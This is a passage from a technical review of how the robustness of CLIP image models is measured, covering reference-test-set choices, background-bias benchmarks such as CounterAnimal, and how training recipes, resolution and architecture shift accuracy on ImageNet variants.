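logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

Effective robustness is again the actual variant accuracy minus the predicted accuracy. Each model is now a point in three-dimensional space, and the predictions lie on a plane instead of a line. The values of w₁, w₂ and b are those that best fit the plane to the points. If w₂ is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier line.

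In the invented example, w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and b = −0.5 would predict 48% for both models. Both would then have an effective robustness of zero.

Fitting a plane reliably requires models with many combinations of the two scores, so the team trained models on 5% to 50% of each dataset and on mixtures of two datasets. The comparison of ImageNet with LAION used 107 models: 37 trained on ImageNet, 14 on up to 15 million LAION pairs, and 56 on mixtures. For each variant, the team fitted one line and one plane to all 107 models.

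| Variant | R², one reference | R², two references | LAION models' mean effective robustness, one reference | The same, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.42 points | −0.03 points |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.48 points | −0.65 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.71 points | −1.10 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.24 points | +1.77 points |

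On ImageNet-R, the single line fits badly because it runs between two groups of models. The LAION models averaged 9.48 points above it and the ImageNet models 9.45 points below it, a gap of almost 19 points. With two references, the gap was 0.1 points.

Adding a second predictor can never lower R² on the models used for the fit, so the tiny rise on ImageNet-V2 means little by itself. But with 107 models, overfitting from one extra predictor can't explain the rise on ImageNet-R from 0.216 to 0.982. The second reference score contains information about ImageNet-R accuracy that the ImageNet score lacks.

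The YFCC models' average advantage across the four variants also shrank, from 2.59 to 0.77 points. The method had a similar effect on the small CIFAR photographs. ImageNet classifiers had seemed unusually robust on CIFAR-10.2 when CIFAR-10 was the only reference, but adding an ImageNet reference reduced their average advantage from 3.91 to 0.56 points.

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers. This challenges the work of Fang and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues, who measured robustness with ImageNet as the only reference. Using only ImageNet may also help explain why YFCC did best on none of the variants in the six-source comparison. YFCC comes from Flickr, as much of ImageNet does, so ImageNet may understate the general accuracy of YFCC models less than that of models trained on other sources. But a mismatch with ImageNet would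 tend to make a source look better on every variant, so it doesn't easily explain why RedCaps did best on ObjectNet and Shutterstock did best on sketches.

### What the plane may hide

An effective robustness of zero means that the plane predicted a model's score correctly. It doesn't show that the model's training gave it no advantage on the variant, because the plane's prediction can already include that advantage. Let g be the average of logit(x) and logit(y), and let d be logit(y) − logit(x). The formula for the plane then becomes

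logit(β) = (w₁ + w₂) · g + ½(w₂ − w₁) · d + b

Here g is a rough measure of general accuracy. The difference d tends to be higher for models trained on LAION than for models trained on ImageNet, so it almost identifies the training data. If w₂ is larger than w₁, the plane predicts a higher variant score for LAION-trained models than for ImageNet-trained models with the same general accuracy. That predicted difference no longer counts as effective robustness, whatever its cause.

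When Shi and colleagues used the YFCC test set as the only reference, the YFCC and ImageNet models had similar accuracy on ImageNet-R. If the mismatched reference were the whole explanation, the ImageNet models should have looked more robust, as they did on ImageNet-V2. They didn't, which suggests that either training on YFCC helps with renditions or the YFCC test set resembles ImageNet-R more than ImageNet does.

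### Renditions in the LAION test set

The LAION test set probably contains some of the drawings and other renditions whose effect is in question. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that renditions make up 7.9% to 13.9% of LAION as a whole. At that rate, about 1,600 to 2,800 of the test set's 20,400 images would be renditions. The true share could be higher or lower, since the test set includes only images whose captions name exactly one ImageNet class.

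Holding the LAION score constant therefore partly controls for a model's ability to recognise drawings. This is a reasonable way to test whether LAION models generalise beyond their training data, but a poor way to test whether LAION's drawings help on ImageNet-R, because it removes some of the effect being measured.

In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments with photographs and renditions, the model trained only on LAION's photographs was less than half as accurate on renditions as the one trained on a random LAION sample. Neither model was trained on ImageNet, so an unfair ImageNet reference can't explain that gap.

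The case that ImageNet is an unfair reference is stronger on ImageNet-V2, which consists of ordinary photographs. The LAION models' small advantage disappeared on that benchmark, and the two single-reference comparisons with YFCC contradicted each other. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, a LAION test set containing only photographs would be a better test. If the plane still fitted as well with that reference, the drawings in the present test set could not be the reason for the fit.

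### Models that the method does not cover

The method requires a test set that matches each model's training data, so it can't be applied directly to OpenAI's CLIP, whose data are private. Shi and colleagues also left out ImageNet-A because its filtered images behave differently in such analyses, so their results don't cover the variant on which CLIP had its largest lead over the ResNet-101.

The plane also fits some models trained on other data less well. On ImageNet-R, OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 models trained on LAION-400M were 39.80 points above the single-reference prediction and still 7.49 points above the two-reference prediction. On ImageNet-Sketch, they went from 38.92 points above the first prediction to 1.31 points below the second. The second reference accounts for about four-fifths of their advantage on ImageNet-R and all of it on ImageNet-Sketch.

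The remaining 7.49 points could be real robustness, but the plane was also extrapolated far beyond the models used to fit it. Those LAION models had convolutional image encoders and trained on at most 15 million pairs, whereas OpenCLIP's models have transformer image encoders and trained on about 400 million. A slight error in the plane's slope could therefore produce a large error in its predictions for OpenCLIP.

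SLIP models, which combine CLIP's objective with SimCLR's matching of altered images, also kept an average advantage of 3.19 points when trained on YFCC. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this, because the altered images may change what counts as the training data.

Two references also should not replace one when all the models come from the same source. The team ranked the LAION models by effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, first with the LAION reference alone and then with both references. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of −0.49, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. The LAION models were so close to the plane on ImageNet-V2 that much of their order may be noise.

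### Variants aimed at ImageNet models' weaknesses

Even with a fair reference, the variants themselves may favour CLIP, because they were designed to expose the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet. CLIP learned from other images and may have weaknesses that these test sets miss. Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal, the set of animal photographs with easy and hard backgrounds, to look for such weaknesses.

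The team used a CLIP model's accuracy to class backgrounds as easy or hard. To check whether the hard backgrounds were also rare in web data, they looked at the 100 LAION-5B images that best matched each animal's name. Of the 100 images for polar bears, 17 showed the animal on snow and one showed it on grass. Most of the animals they counted fitted this pattern. Arctic foxes were one exception, appearing on grass slightly more often than on snow.

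Wang and colleagues also repeated the selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of CLIP. This is the cleanest available test of whether the choice of selecting model decides which training regime looks robust. The table shows the drop from the easy to the hard group for four models with a ViT-B/32 image encoder:

| Training data | Drop, backgrounds selected with CLIP | Drop, backgrounds selected with the ResNet-50 |
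|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 15.5 points | 22.9 points |
| OpenAI's image-text pairs | 23.5 points | 19.8 points |
| LAION-2B | 24.2 points | 19.7 points |
| LAION-400M | 30.2 points | 19.7 points |

The ImageNet-trained model has the smallest drop in one version and the largest in the other. The difference in the second version is modest, at about three points, but the order changes as the selection argument predicts. That argument supports the complaint that the usual variants favour CLIP, and it applies equally to CounterAnimal's bias towards ImageNet-trained models.

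Some of the drop in the original version also depends on the prompt wording. Wang and colleagues selected the photographs with a single template, "A photo of" followed by the animal's name. When they switched to OpenAI's 80 templates, the LAION-400M model's drop fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points, and the OpenAI model's drop fell from 23.5 to 20.1.

Because drops also depend on overall accuracy, it is fairer to compare models with similar accuracy on the easy group:

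| Model | Easy group | Hard group |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 81.8% | 68.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% |

In each pair, the ImageNet-trained model does better on CounterAnimal's hard group by only 1.6 to 4.7 points, far less than CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch.

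Among CLIP models, more data of the same kind helped little. Replacing LAION-400M with LAION-2B reduced the ViT-L/14's drop from 17.6 to 16.0 points, and switching from LAION-2B to the more carefully filtered DataComp reduced it to 9.4. Larger networks also had smaller drops.

### Why CLIP might rely on backgrounds

Wang and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect such weaknesses. In their model, every image has two features, one for the animal and one for the background, and the background agrees with the class in nearly all training images. Two linear encoders learn from a simplified contrastive loss, which rewards any feature that helps match images with their captions. If the background feature is strong enough, the trained model misclassifies at least about half of the images whose background contradicts the class, which is no better than guessing between the two classes.

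The theorem shows that contrastive training doesn't remove a misleading cue by itself. It assumes that the background is a strong cue, and it doesn't show that ordinary classification would do better. The team therefore fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP models on images in which each of nine object classes usually appeared with its own background colour, then tested them with other colours. Accuracy fell sharply with both the contrastive loss and ordinary supervised training. For a ResNet-50, it fell from 95.7% to 0.8% with the contrastive loss and from 94.4% to 5.3% with supervised training. Before fine-tuning, changing the colours had lowered the same model's accuracy by only 1.3 points, so the larger drop came from the new training images.

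### Replies to CounterAnimal

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* also reports figures that help separate the effect of the background from other causes. For a ViT-L/14 CLIP model, cutting out the animal and placing it on plain grey reduced the gap between the groups from 15.0 to 8.5 points. By this estimate, the background causes a little under half of the gap, and the hard photographs are harder for other reasons as well. With AlphaCLIP, which receives the animal's outline as an extra input, the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. That is weaker evidence against the background explanation, because the background is still in AlphaCLIP's input.

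CLIP has a mixed record on misleading cues in other tests. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) compares models on ten ways an ImageNet photograph can be unusual. CLIP models were generally more robust than other models on six of the ten, but followed much the same trend as the others on unusual backgrounds. This result is more consistent with the small differences on CounterAnimal than with the claim that CLIP is especially dependent on backgrounds.

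*From What to How* reports that CLIP handles spurious correlations better than linear classifiers do. It tests how well a model's score for a class separates real examples of the class from images that contain only a misleading cue. The cues included 50 already known from work on ImageNet, so the result may not carry over to cues that are common only in web data.

CounterAnimal remains in use despite these objections. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that alter a model's internal image vectors, includes it and attributes the drop to CLIP's reliance on backgrounds. The masking results suggest that this reliance explains only part of the drop.

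### Test images that are no longer unfamiliar

A related objection is that images unlike those in ImageNet may still resemble web data. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs altered with blur, noise and similar effects. Web collections already contain many blurred and noisy pictures, so a high score on ImageNet-C may show only that a model has trained on such pictures.

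Their replacement uses six artificial distortions meant to be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. The distance from LAION, measured using a CLIP model's image features, was about 70 for these images and 40 for ImageNet-C. The scores of nine models pre-trained on LAION-2B had a standard deviation of about 27 points on the replacement, compared with about 10 on other robustness test sets.

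The wider spread is weak evidence that the images are unfamiliar, because the team made each distortion range in strength from nearly harmless to almost impossible. The distance measurement is more relevant. LAION-C also shows that a fairer test can be less like real use, since few users will ever need to classify photographs rebuilt as mosaics.

### Robustness claims and raw accuracy

These objections don't change how many images a model classified correctly. CLIP is far more accurate than the ResNet-101 on ImageNet-R, so someone who needs to sort cartoons and paintings has good reason to choose it, even if it trained on similar pictures. The objections do weaken the claim that CLIP will also be more accurate on a new kind of image that neither model has trained on.

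In CounterAnimal, which ViT-B/32 has the smaller accuracy drop, the ImageNet-trained one or OpenAI's, depends on whether the backgrounds were selected using CLIP or the ResNet-50. But the ImageNet-trained model is more accurate on the hard group in both versions, by 18.7 points with the CLIP selection and by 8.3 with the ResNet-50 selection. The size of a raw accuracy difference therefore still depends on how the images were chosen, even when its direction doesn't.

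Adding a second reference also doesn't remove the disagreement between ImageNet and its variants. It can explain why a LAION model does better on ImageNet-R than its ImageNet score predicts, but someone who knows only the ImageNet score will still underestimate the model's ImageNet-R score. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scores higher than LAION's on ImageNet-A but lower on ImageNet-Sketch. These rankings compare the models' scores directly, so they conflict whichever reference is used.

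## Changing the training recipe while the data source stays the same

Changing the training recipe can affect scores on ImageNet and its variants differently, even when the image-text pairs stay the same. In *Scaling (Down) CLIP*, Li and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 CLIP models on 25 million pairs from WebLI, a large collection of images and text from the public web. Going through the pairs 32 times instead of 16 did not improve accuracy on ImageNet, but it did on ImageNet-A and, more clearly, on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

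A team that watched only the ImageNet score would have stopped after 16 passes. ImageNet-A's curved relation to ImageNet can't explain the result, because a curve also predicts no change on ImageNet-A when ImageNet accuracy stays the same. Li and colleagues don't offer an explanation. One guess is that a sample of 25 million pairs contains plenty of ordinary photographs but few drawings and odd scenes, so the model needs more passes to learn from the rarer images.

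With 400 million pairs, longer training raised ImageNet accuracy too, so the separation depends on the amount of data. The average over six variants also followed much the same course as ImageNet accuracy, so reporting only the average would have hidden the separation. Most results in *Scaling (Down) CLIP* appear as plots without a table, so it is uncertain how large the gains are and how far they exceed the variation between training runs.

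### Objectives, augmentation and architecture

Li and colleagues also compared four ways of training a ViT-B/32 CLIP model on the same data:

- CLIP, with the ordinary contrastive loss and no augmentation;
- SLIP, which adds SimCLR's image-matching task and needs about twice as much computation;
- FLIP, which hides half of each image's patches during training and doubles the batch size;
- CLIP with data augmentation, which randomly crops, mirrors or distorts the training images.

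SLIP had the highest ImageNet accuracy when the models had seen fewer than a billion training samples. At equal ImageNet accuracy, however, it did no better than the others on the variants, so any gain there was what its higher ImageNet accuracy would predict. Models trained with augmentation, by contrast, scored higher on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R than models with the same ImageNet accuracy trained without it. Augmentation helped only when the models went through the data several times, and with a single pass it lowered zero-shot accuracy.

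The SLIP result fits poorly with Shi and colleagues' finding that SLIP models trained on YFCC kept an advantage of about three points even with two reference test sets. The two results come from different data and different measures of robustness, and either difference could explain the mismatch.

Models with different architectures can also score differently on the variants at similar ImageNet accuracy. Li and colleagues trained five networks that need similar amounts of computation: ViT-B/32, Swin-T (another transformer), ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T (a newer convolutional network) and Mixer-B/32, which uses neither convolution nor attention. At similar ImageNet accuracy, the two transformers did better on the variants, especially on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50s were used to select ImageNet-A's images, which may explain some of the ResNet-50's disadvantage on it. Larger transformers also beat smaller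 ones on most variants at the same ImageNet accuracy. These results also appear only in plots.

### Eight changes on the same 2.3 billion pairs

The most detailed published figures come from Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, who describe a family of image encoders from Meta. They started with an ordinary CLIP recipe for a ViT-L/14 and changed it in eight steps, keeping each change when they added the next. Every model learned from the same 2.3 billion image-text pairs. The changes were:

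1. Progressive resolution. The original model trained on 12 billion samples at 224 pixels. The new one saw a third of them at 98 pixels, a third at 154 and a third at 224, which halved the computation.
2. Larger batches. Doubling the batch size to about 64,000 pairs raised the number of samples to 24 billion and used up the saved computation.
3. Another optimiser, LAMB, with a learning rate four times as high.
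4. A final stage at 336 pixels, with more of the earlier training at low resolution to keep the computation the same.
5. Rotary position embedding, another way of encoding where each patch lies in the image.
6. Attention pooling, an extra block that combines information from the patches into the image vector.
7. Augmentation by heavy random cropping, mirroring, and changes of brightness and saturation.
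8. Mask regularisation, an extra loss that trains the model to give a patch the same features whether it is visible or hidden.

| Recipe after each change | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 78.9% | 71.9% | 73.7% | 68.3% | 91.1% | 67.8% |
| Progressive resolution | 78.9% | 71.8% | 72.4% | 69.9% | 90.5% | 67.0% |
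| Larger batches | 79.5% | 72.8% | 74.1% | 71.8% | 91.0% | 68.1% |
| LAMB, higher learning rate | 79.9% | 73.3% | 74.3% | 73.5% | 91.5% | 68.6% |
| Final stage at 336 pixels | 80.4% | 73.8% | 75.6% | 79.2% | 92.0% | 68.8% |
| Rotary position embedding | 80.7% | 74.1% | 77.4% | 80.9% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| Attention pooling | 81.0% | 74.8% | 78.4% | 82.9% | 93.4% | 69.9% |
| Augmentation | 81.1% | 75.2% | 80.8% | 83.1% | 93.5% | 71.2% |
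| Mask regularisation | 81.3% | 75.3% | 80.9% | 82.8% | 93.8% | 71.2% |
| Total change | +2.4 | +3.4 | +7.2 | +14.5 | +2.7 | +3.4 |

Progressive resolution left ImageNet accuracy at 78.9%, but accuracy rose by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A and fell by 1.3 on ObjectNet, 0.6 on ImageNet-R and 0.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. Progressive resolution also used half the computation, so a fairer comparison combines it with the larger batches. At roughly equal computation, the combination raised accuracy by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 3.5 on ImageNet-A, and lowered it by 0.1 on ImageNet-R.

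Later changes affected different variants. The 336-pixel stage added 0.5 points on ImageNet, 5.7 on ImageNet-A and only 0.2 on ImageNet-Sketch. Augmentation added 0.1 on ImageNet and 0.2 on ImageNet-A, but 2.4 on ObjectNet and 1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch. If all the variants measured one general kind of robustness, a change that greatly helped one should have helped the others as well.

Bolya and colleagues summarise robustness as the average of all six scores, including ImageNet. This average rose by 5.6 points over the eight changes. ImageNet-A accounts for 43% of that rise, and for about two-thirds of the rise at the 336-pixel stage. A large gain in "average robustness" can therefore come mainly from ImageNet-A.

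Rotary position embedding and attention pooling change the network, so they aren't part of the training regime. Excluding them, the other six changes together added 1.8 points on ImageNet, 4.4 on ObjectNet and 10.8 on ImageNet-A, so the gains were still larger on the two variant benchmarks.

### What the order of the changes hides

Each row shows the effect of adding a change to all the earlier ones, so another order could give different figures. For example, Bolya and colleagues say the high learning rate helps the model adapt to several resolutions, so it might have helped less without progressive resolution. Rotary position embedding might also matter less to a model trained at a single resolution. Augmentation added almost nothing on ImageNet-A when accuracy there was already 82.9%, but it might have added more if accuracy had been 68.3%. The order doesn't affect the total changes, which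 compare only the original and final recipes.

The smallest score differences between steps are also within sampling error. The 0.3-point drop on ImageNet-A after mask regularisation is about 22 of its 7,500 images. Bolya and colleagues kept the changes that helped and mention several that didn't, including a larger text encoder and random changes of hue or contrast. Choosing changes by their scores on these benchmarks probably makes the final recipe look slightly better than it would on new test sets.

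Bolya and colleagues compared the original and final recipes on three sizes of transformer. The final recipe kept its advantage at each size, and the gap on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A grew with model size.

Changing a single training setting can move accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-R in opposite directions. In a separate experiment, Bolya and colleagues further trained a smaller CLIP model (the student) to imitate their largest one (the teacher). When they doubled the teacher's temperature, which spreads its probabilities more evenly over the possible matches, the student's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 71.8% on ImageNet, rose from 83.0% to 83.6% on ImageNet-R, and stayed at 50.2% on ImageNet-A. At the normal temperature, all three scores rose.

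### Gains beyond what the ImageNet score predicts

ImageNet-A accuracy rose by 14.5 points and ImageNet accuracy by 2.4. Among strong models, ImageNet-A accuracy normally rises much faster than ImageNet accuracy, so this difference alone doesn't show that the ImageNet-A gain is off-trend. That requires estimating how much ImageNet-A accuracy would rise if a model improved by 2.4 points on ImageNet in some ordinary way.

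A rough estimate can come from making a model larger. Li, Wang and Xie (2023), in *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training*, tested OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, which trained on the same data. The larger model's accuracy was 75.5% instead of 63.3% on ImageNet and 70.8% instead of 31.6% on ImageNet-A. On the logit scale these gains are 0.58 and 1.66, a ratio of 2.9. The new recipe's ImageNet gain is 0.15 on the logit scale, so the expected gain on ImageNet-A is about 0.43. Starting from 68.3%, that leads to 76.8%, a gain of 8.5 points. The same calculation for the other variants gives:

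| Variant | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 3.0 points | 3.4 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.8 points | 3.4 points |
| ImageNet-R | 2.2 points | 2.7 points |
| ObjectNet | 4.8 points | 7.2 points |
| ImageNet-A | 8.5 points | 14.5 points |

The ImageNet score alone predicts more than half of the gain on ImageNet-A, but the remaining six points are probably a real departure from the trend. The ObjectNet score also rose more than expected. Scores on the other three variants stayed close to the prediction.

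Two models are a weak basis for a trend line, and OpenAI's models were trained on different data and tested with somewhat different procedures. But a line through the same two model sizes trained on LAION-400M predicts slightly smaller gains on every variant, which makes the results on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet look more unusual.

### Whether ImageNet depends on data and robustness on technique

Bolya and colleagues suggest, based on their eight changes, that ImageNet accuracy scales more with data, while robustness can scale with better training techniques. Their experiment supports only the claim about techniques. All the models were trained on the same 2.3 billion pairs, so the small gain on ImageNet can't show what more or better data would have done.

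Li, Wang and Xie varied the data instead, training a larger transformer, ViT-H/14, with the same schedule on two public collections, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B. Switching from LAION-2B to DataComp-1B raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.9% to 81.5%, a gain of 3.6 points, which is more than Bolya and colleagues gained from all eight changes. ImageNet-A accuracy rose by 10.7 points, compared with about 12.5 expected from the trend across the OpenAI models. The gain from better data was thus roughly in line with the trend, whereas the new recipe raised ImageNet-A accuracy by much more than the trend predicts.

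This fits the conclusion fairly well for ImageNet-A, but the conclusion doesn't hold for the variants in general, because robustness to a change of style does scale with the right data. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, replacing some of LAION's photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly affected accuracy on photographs.

Another experiment in *Perception Encoder* also counts against a simple division. Bolya and colleagues trained an existing image model further on videos, using captions that language models had written. They averaged the vectors of eight frames from each clip and matched the result with the caption. The source of the videos stayed the same while their number grew:

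| Videos | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 78.6% | 86.6% | 90.3% |
| 6 million | 84.2% | 79.0% | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| 11 million | 84.2% | 79.2% | 87.2% | 91.8% |
| 17 million | 84.2% | 79.2% | 87.7% | 92.0% |

ImageNet accuracy levelled off at 6 million videos, but with more data ObjectNet accuracy rose another 1.0 point and ImageNet-A another 0.9. These gains are small, but both scores rose at every step between 6 and 17 million videos, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

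ImageNet's labels may partly explain the plateau. A model with 84% accuracy probably makes many of its remaining "errors" on images that show objects from more than one class, where better recognition wouldn't help. Accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A may therefore keep rising as recognition improves, even after ImageNet accuracy has leveled off.

### Why resolution matters more for some test sets

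Li, Wang and Xie also added a final stage at 336 pixels to one of their models, a ViT-G/14 trained on DataComp-1B. Their training method, CLIPA, uses small images for most of the training and larger ones only at the end. The gains are similar to those of Bolya and colleagues:

| Test set | Gain in *Perception Encoder* (ViT-L/14) | Gain with CLIPA (ViT-G/14) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
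| ImageNet-V2 | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| ImageNet-R | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| ObjectNet | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
| ImageNet-A | 5.7 points | 4.2 points |

The two models differ in size and training data, so the agreement is good evidence that resolution affects ImageNet-A and ObjectNet more than the others.

The likely reason is the size of the object in the picture. Both transformers cut an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so an image 224 pixels wide gives 256 patches and one 336 pixels wide gives 576. An object that fills a tenth of the picture covers about 26 patches at the lower resolution and 58 at the higher one. The extra detail can determine whether the model recognises a small insect on a leaf, but a line drawing that fills the frame is usually just as recognisable at the lower resolution.

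In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) provide evidence on how objects are framed in each test set. They rescaled every image to 36 sizes and cropped a 224-pixel square at nine positions at each size, which gave 324 views per image. Then they recorded which views each of six networks classified correctly.

For a ResNet-50, enlarging the ImageNet-A images and keeping only the centre raised accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. When the network could use views of any size but from only one position, accuracy was higher at the centre than at the worst position by about 25 points on ImageNet-A and 23 points on ObjectNet, but by only about one to five points on the other test sets. So objects in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet tend to be in the middle of the image and are often too small for the network at normal size. Shrunken views contributed more on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch than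 on the other test sets.

The selection of ImageNet-A probably favoured small objects, because a ResNet-50 is more likely to misclassify every crop of a picture if the object is tiny than if the picture is a close-up. Taesiri and colleagues trace ObjectNet's bias to the tall format of phone photographs. They warn that higher scores on both test sets may partly reflect better framing of the object rather than better recognition of unusual forms or poses.

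Taesiri and colleagues also found that zooming in on the centre helped all the networks trained on ImageNet but didn't help CLIP, even on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which complicates the explanation. They suggest that CLIP needs some background to recognise an object. Training at a higher resolution adds detail without cutting away the background, so it could still help CLIP where zooming doesn't. Researchers could test this directly by sorting the images by object size and checking whether the gain from 336 pixels comes mainly from images with small objects.

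Framing may also account for part of the gain with CLIPA. When testing at 224 pixels, Li, Wang and Xie scaled the shorter side of each image to 256 pixels and kept only the central square, which leaves out 57% of a 9:16 phone photograph. At 336 pixels, they squeezed the whole image into a square. Bolya and colleagues tried both methods on every model and reported the better score, which could be why their gain on ObjectNet was only half as large.

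Testing a model on larger images doesn't bring the same benefit unless the model was also trained on them. In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) trained several models at 224 pixels and tested them at 224, 320 and 384. For a vision transformer with rotary position embedding, average accuracy on 28 classification datasets fell from 27.3% to 24.9%.

### Training mostly on small images

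If resolution matters so much on ImageNet-A, training on small images should be costly there. On ImageNet it costs little, at least for large models. Li, Wang and Xie trained transformers of three sizes on LAION-400M with full-size or shrunken images, and then gave those trained on shrunken images a short final stage at 224 pixels:

| Image size in main training | ViT-S/16 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
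|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 56.7% | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| 112 pixels | 54.7% | 62.9% | 68.9% |
| 64 pixels | 50.5% | 59.9% | 66.2% |

With images 64 pixels wide, which contain only 16 patches, the largest model lost just 3.0 points of ImageNet accuracy, compared with 6.2 for the smallest. Li, Wang and Xie call this an inverse scaling law, because larger models need fewer patches per image. Shrinking the images, which keeps the whole scene, also worked better than hiding most of the patches in full-size ones. With about 16 patches, the ViT-L/16 reached 66.2% on ImageNet with shrunken images and 62.4% with randomly hidden patches.

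Larger models also usually lost less accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. The paper plots these results but doesn't list the numbers, so it is unclear whether accuracy fell most on ImageNet-A.

Two other models trained on LAION-400M allow a more exact comparison because their ImageNet scores are almost the same. One is OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32, trained at 224 pixels. The other is a ViT-B/16 that Li, Wang and Xie trained mostly at 112 pixels and then briefly at 224. Both processed 49 patches per image for most of their training. The finished ViT-B/16, however, divides 224-pixel images into 196 patches, so it can capture finer detail.

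| Test set | ViT-B/32, OpenCLIP | ViT-B/16, CLIPA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.9% | 63.2% | +0.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 55.1% | 55.6% | +0.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 73.4% | 73.2% | −0.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49.4% | 48.7% | −0.7 |
| ObjectNet | 48.9% | 44.3% | −4.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 21.7% | 26.8% | +5.1 |

The model with finer patches is 5.1 points ahead on ImageNet-A, as expected if finer patches help with small objects. But it is 4.6 points behind on ObjectNet, where objects also tend to be small, which doesn't fit that explanation. OpenCLIP's ObjectNet score is uncertain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list 43.9% for a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, with nearly the same scores as here on the other test sets. With their figure, the two models would be almost level on ObjectNet, so finer patches would still bring no clear gain. The models also differ in augmentation and training length,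 so the comparison is only weak evidence about patch size.

The effect of a schedule can also depend on the data. Li, Wang and Xie lengthened the ViT-H/14's final training at 224 pixels and added a stage at 336. With DataComp-1B, ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.3 points and ObjectNet accuracy by 3.3. With LAION-2B, ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.2 points but ObjectNet accuracy fell by 1.2. ImageNet-A accuracy rose by more than five points in both cases. The fall on ObjectNet has no obvious cause, and it could be an artifact, since no repeated run or second test confirms it.

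### A new architecture with a small reversal

CLIMP replaces the transformers in CLIP with Mamba networks, which read their input as a sequence and carry a running memory instead of comparing every patch with every other. Shabtay and colleagues trained CLIMP and several transformer models on the 12 million pairs of CC12M, with the same schedule. The strongest transformer was a ViT-B/16 with rotary position embedding. Compared with the version of CLIMP that uses the text encoder Mamba-2, it scored:

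| Test set | Transformer | CLIMP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 40.7% | 43.5% | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 34.4% | 37.0% | +2.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.4% | 27.0% | −0.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 16.3% | 15.6% | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 47.8% | 46.6% | −1.2 |

CLIMP leads on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 but trails on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. The last two differences are small enough to be sampling error, but the one on ImageNet-R is harder to explain that way. Shabtay and colleagues think the Mamba encoder's spatial features carry over less well to images in a very different style.

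They nevertheless describe CLIMP as more robust because its average over five test sets is higher. That lead comes from ImageNet-O, a set of images from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where CLIMP is 9.7 points ahead. Over the four variants in the table, the averages are 31.6% and 31.5%.

The two models differ in their text encoders as well as their image encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the image encoder. In Shabtay and colleagues' tests, changing only CLIMP's text encoder moved average accuracy by up to 3.5 points. Both image encoders had also trained on ImageNet before training on captions, so their ImageNet scores are not strictly zero-shot. The gap on ImageNet may partly reflect how well each encoder had learned that dataset beforehand.

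### A new objective and two kinds of ImageNet score

In *AspectCLIP*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the loss and kept the data and network fixed. They started from CyCLIP, an earlier method that adds two terms to CLIP's loss. One term makes the similarity of image A with text B match that of image B with text A. The other makes the similarity of two images match the similarity of their captions.

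Yao and colleagues argue that the caption term can mislead a model. Two similar pictures of aeroplanes may have captions about different things, such as aircraft type and artistic style. AspectCLIP therefore sorts the captions into four groups by meaning. It applies CyCLIP's terms in full only within a group, and compares each pair with other groups only through their averages.

All the models in the experiment used a ResNet-50 and were trained on the three million pairs of CC3M, so their accuracy is low. CyCLIP beat CLIP by 1.6 points on ImageNet and by 1.9 to 2.9 points on the variants. AspectCLIP beat CyCLIP by 3.1 points on ImageNet-V2, where it scored 24.2%, but by only 0.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch.

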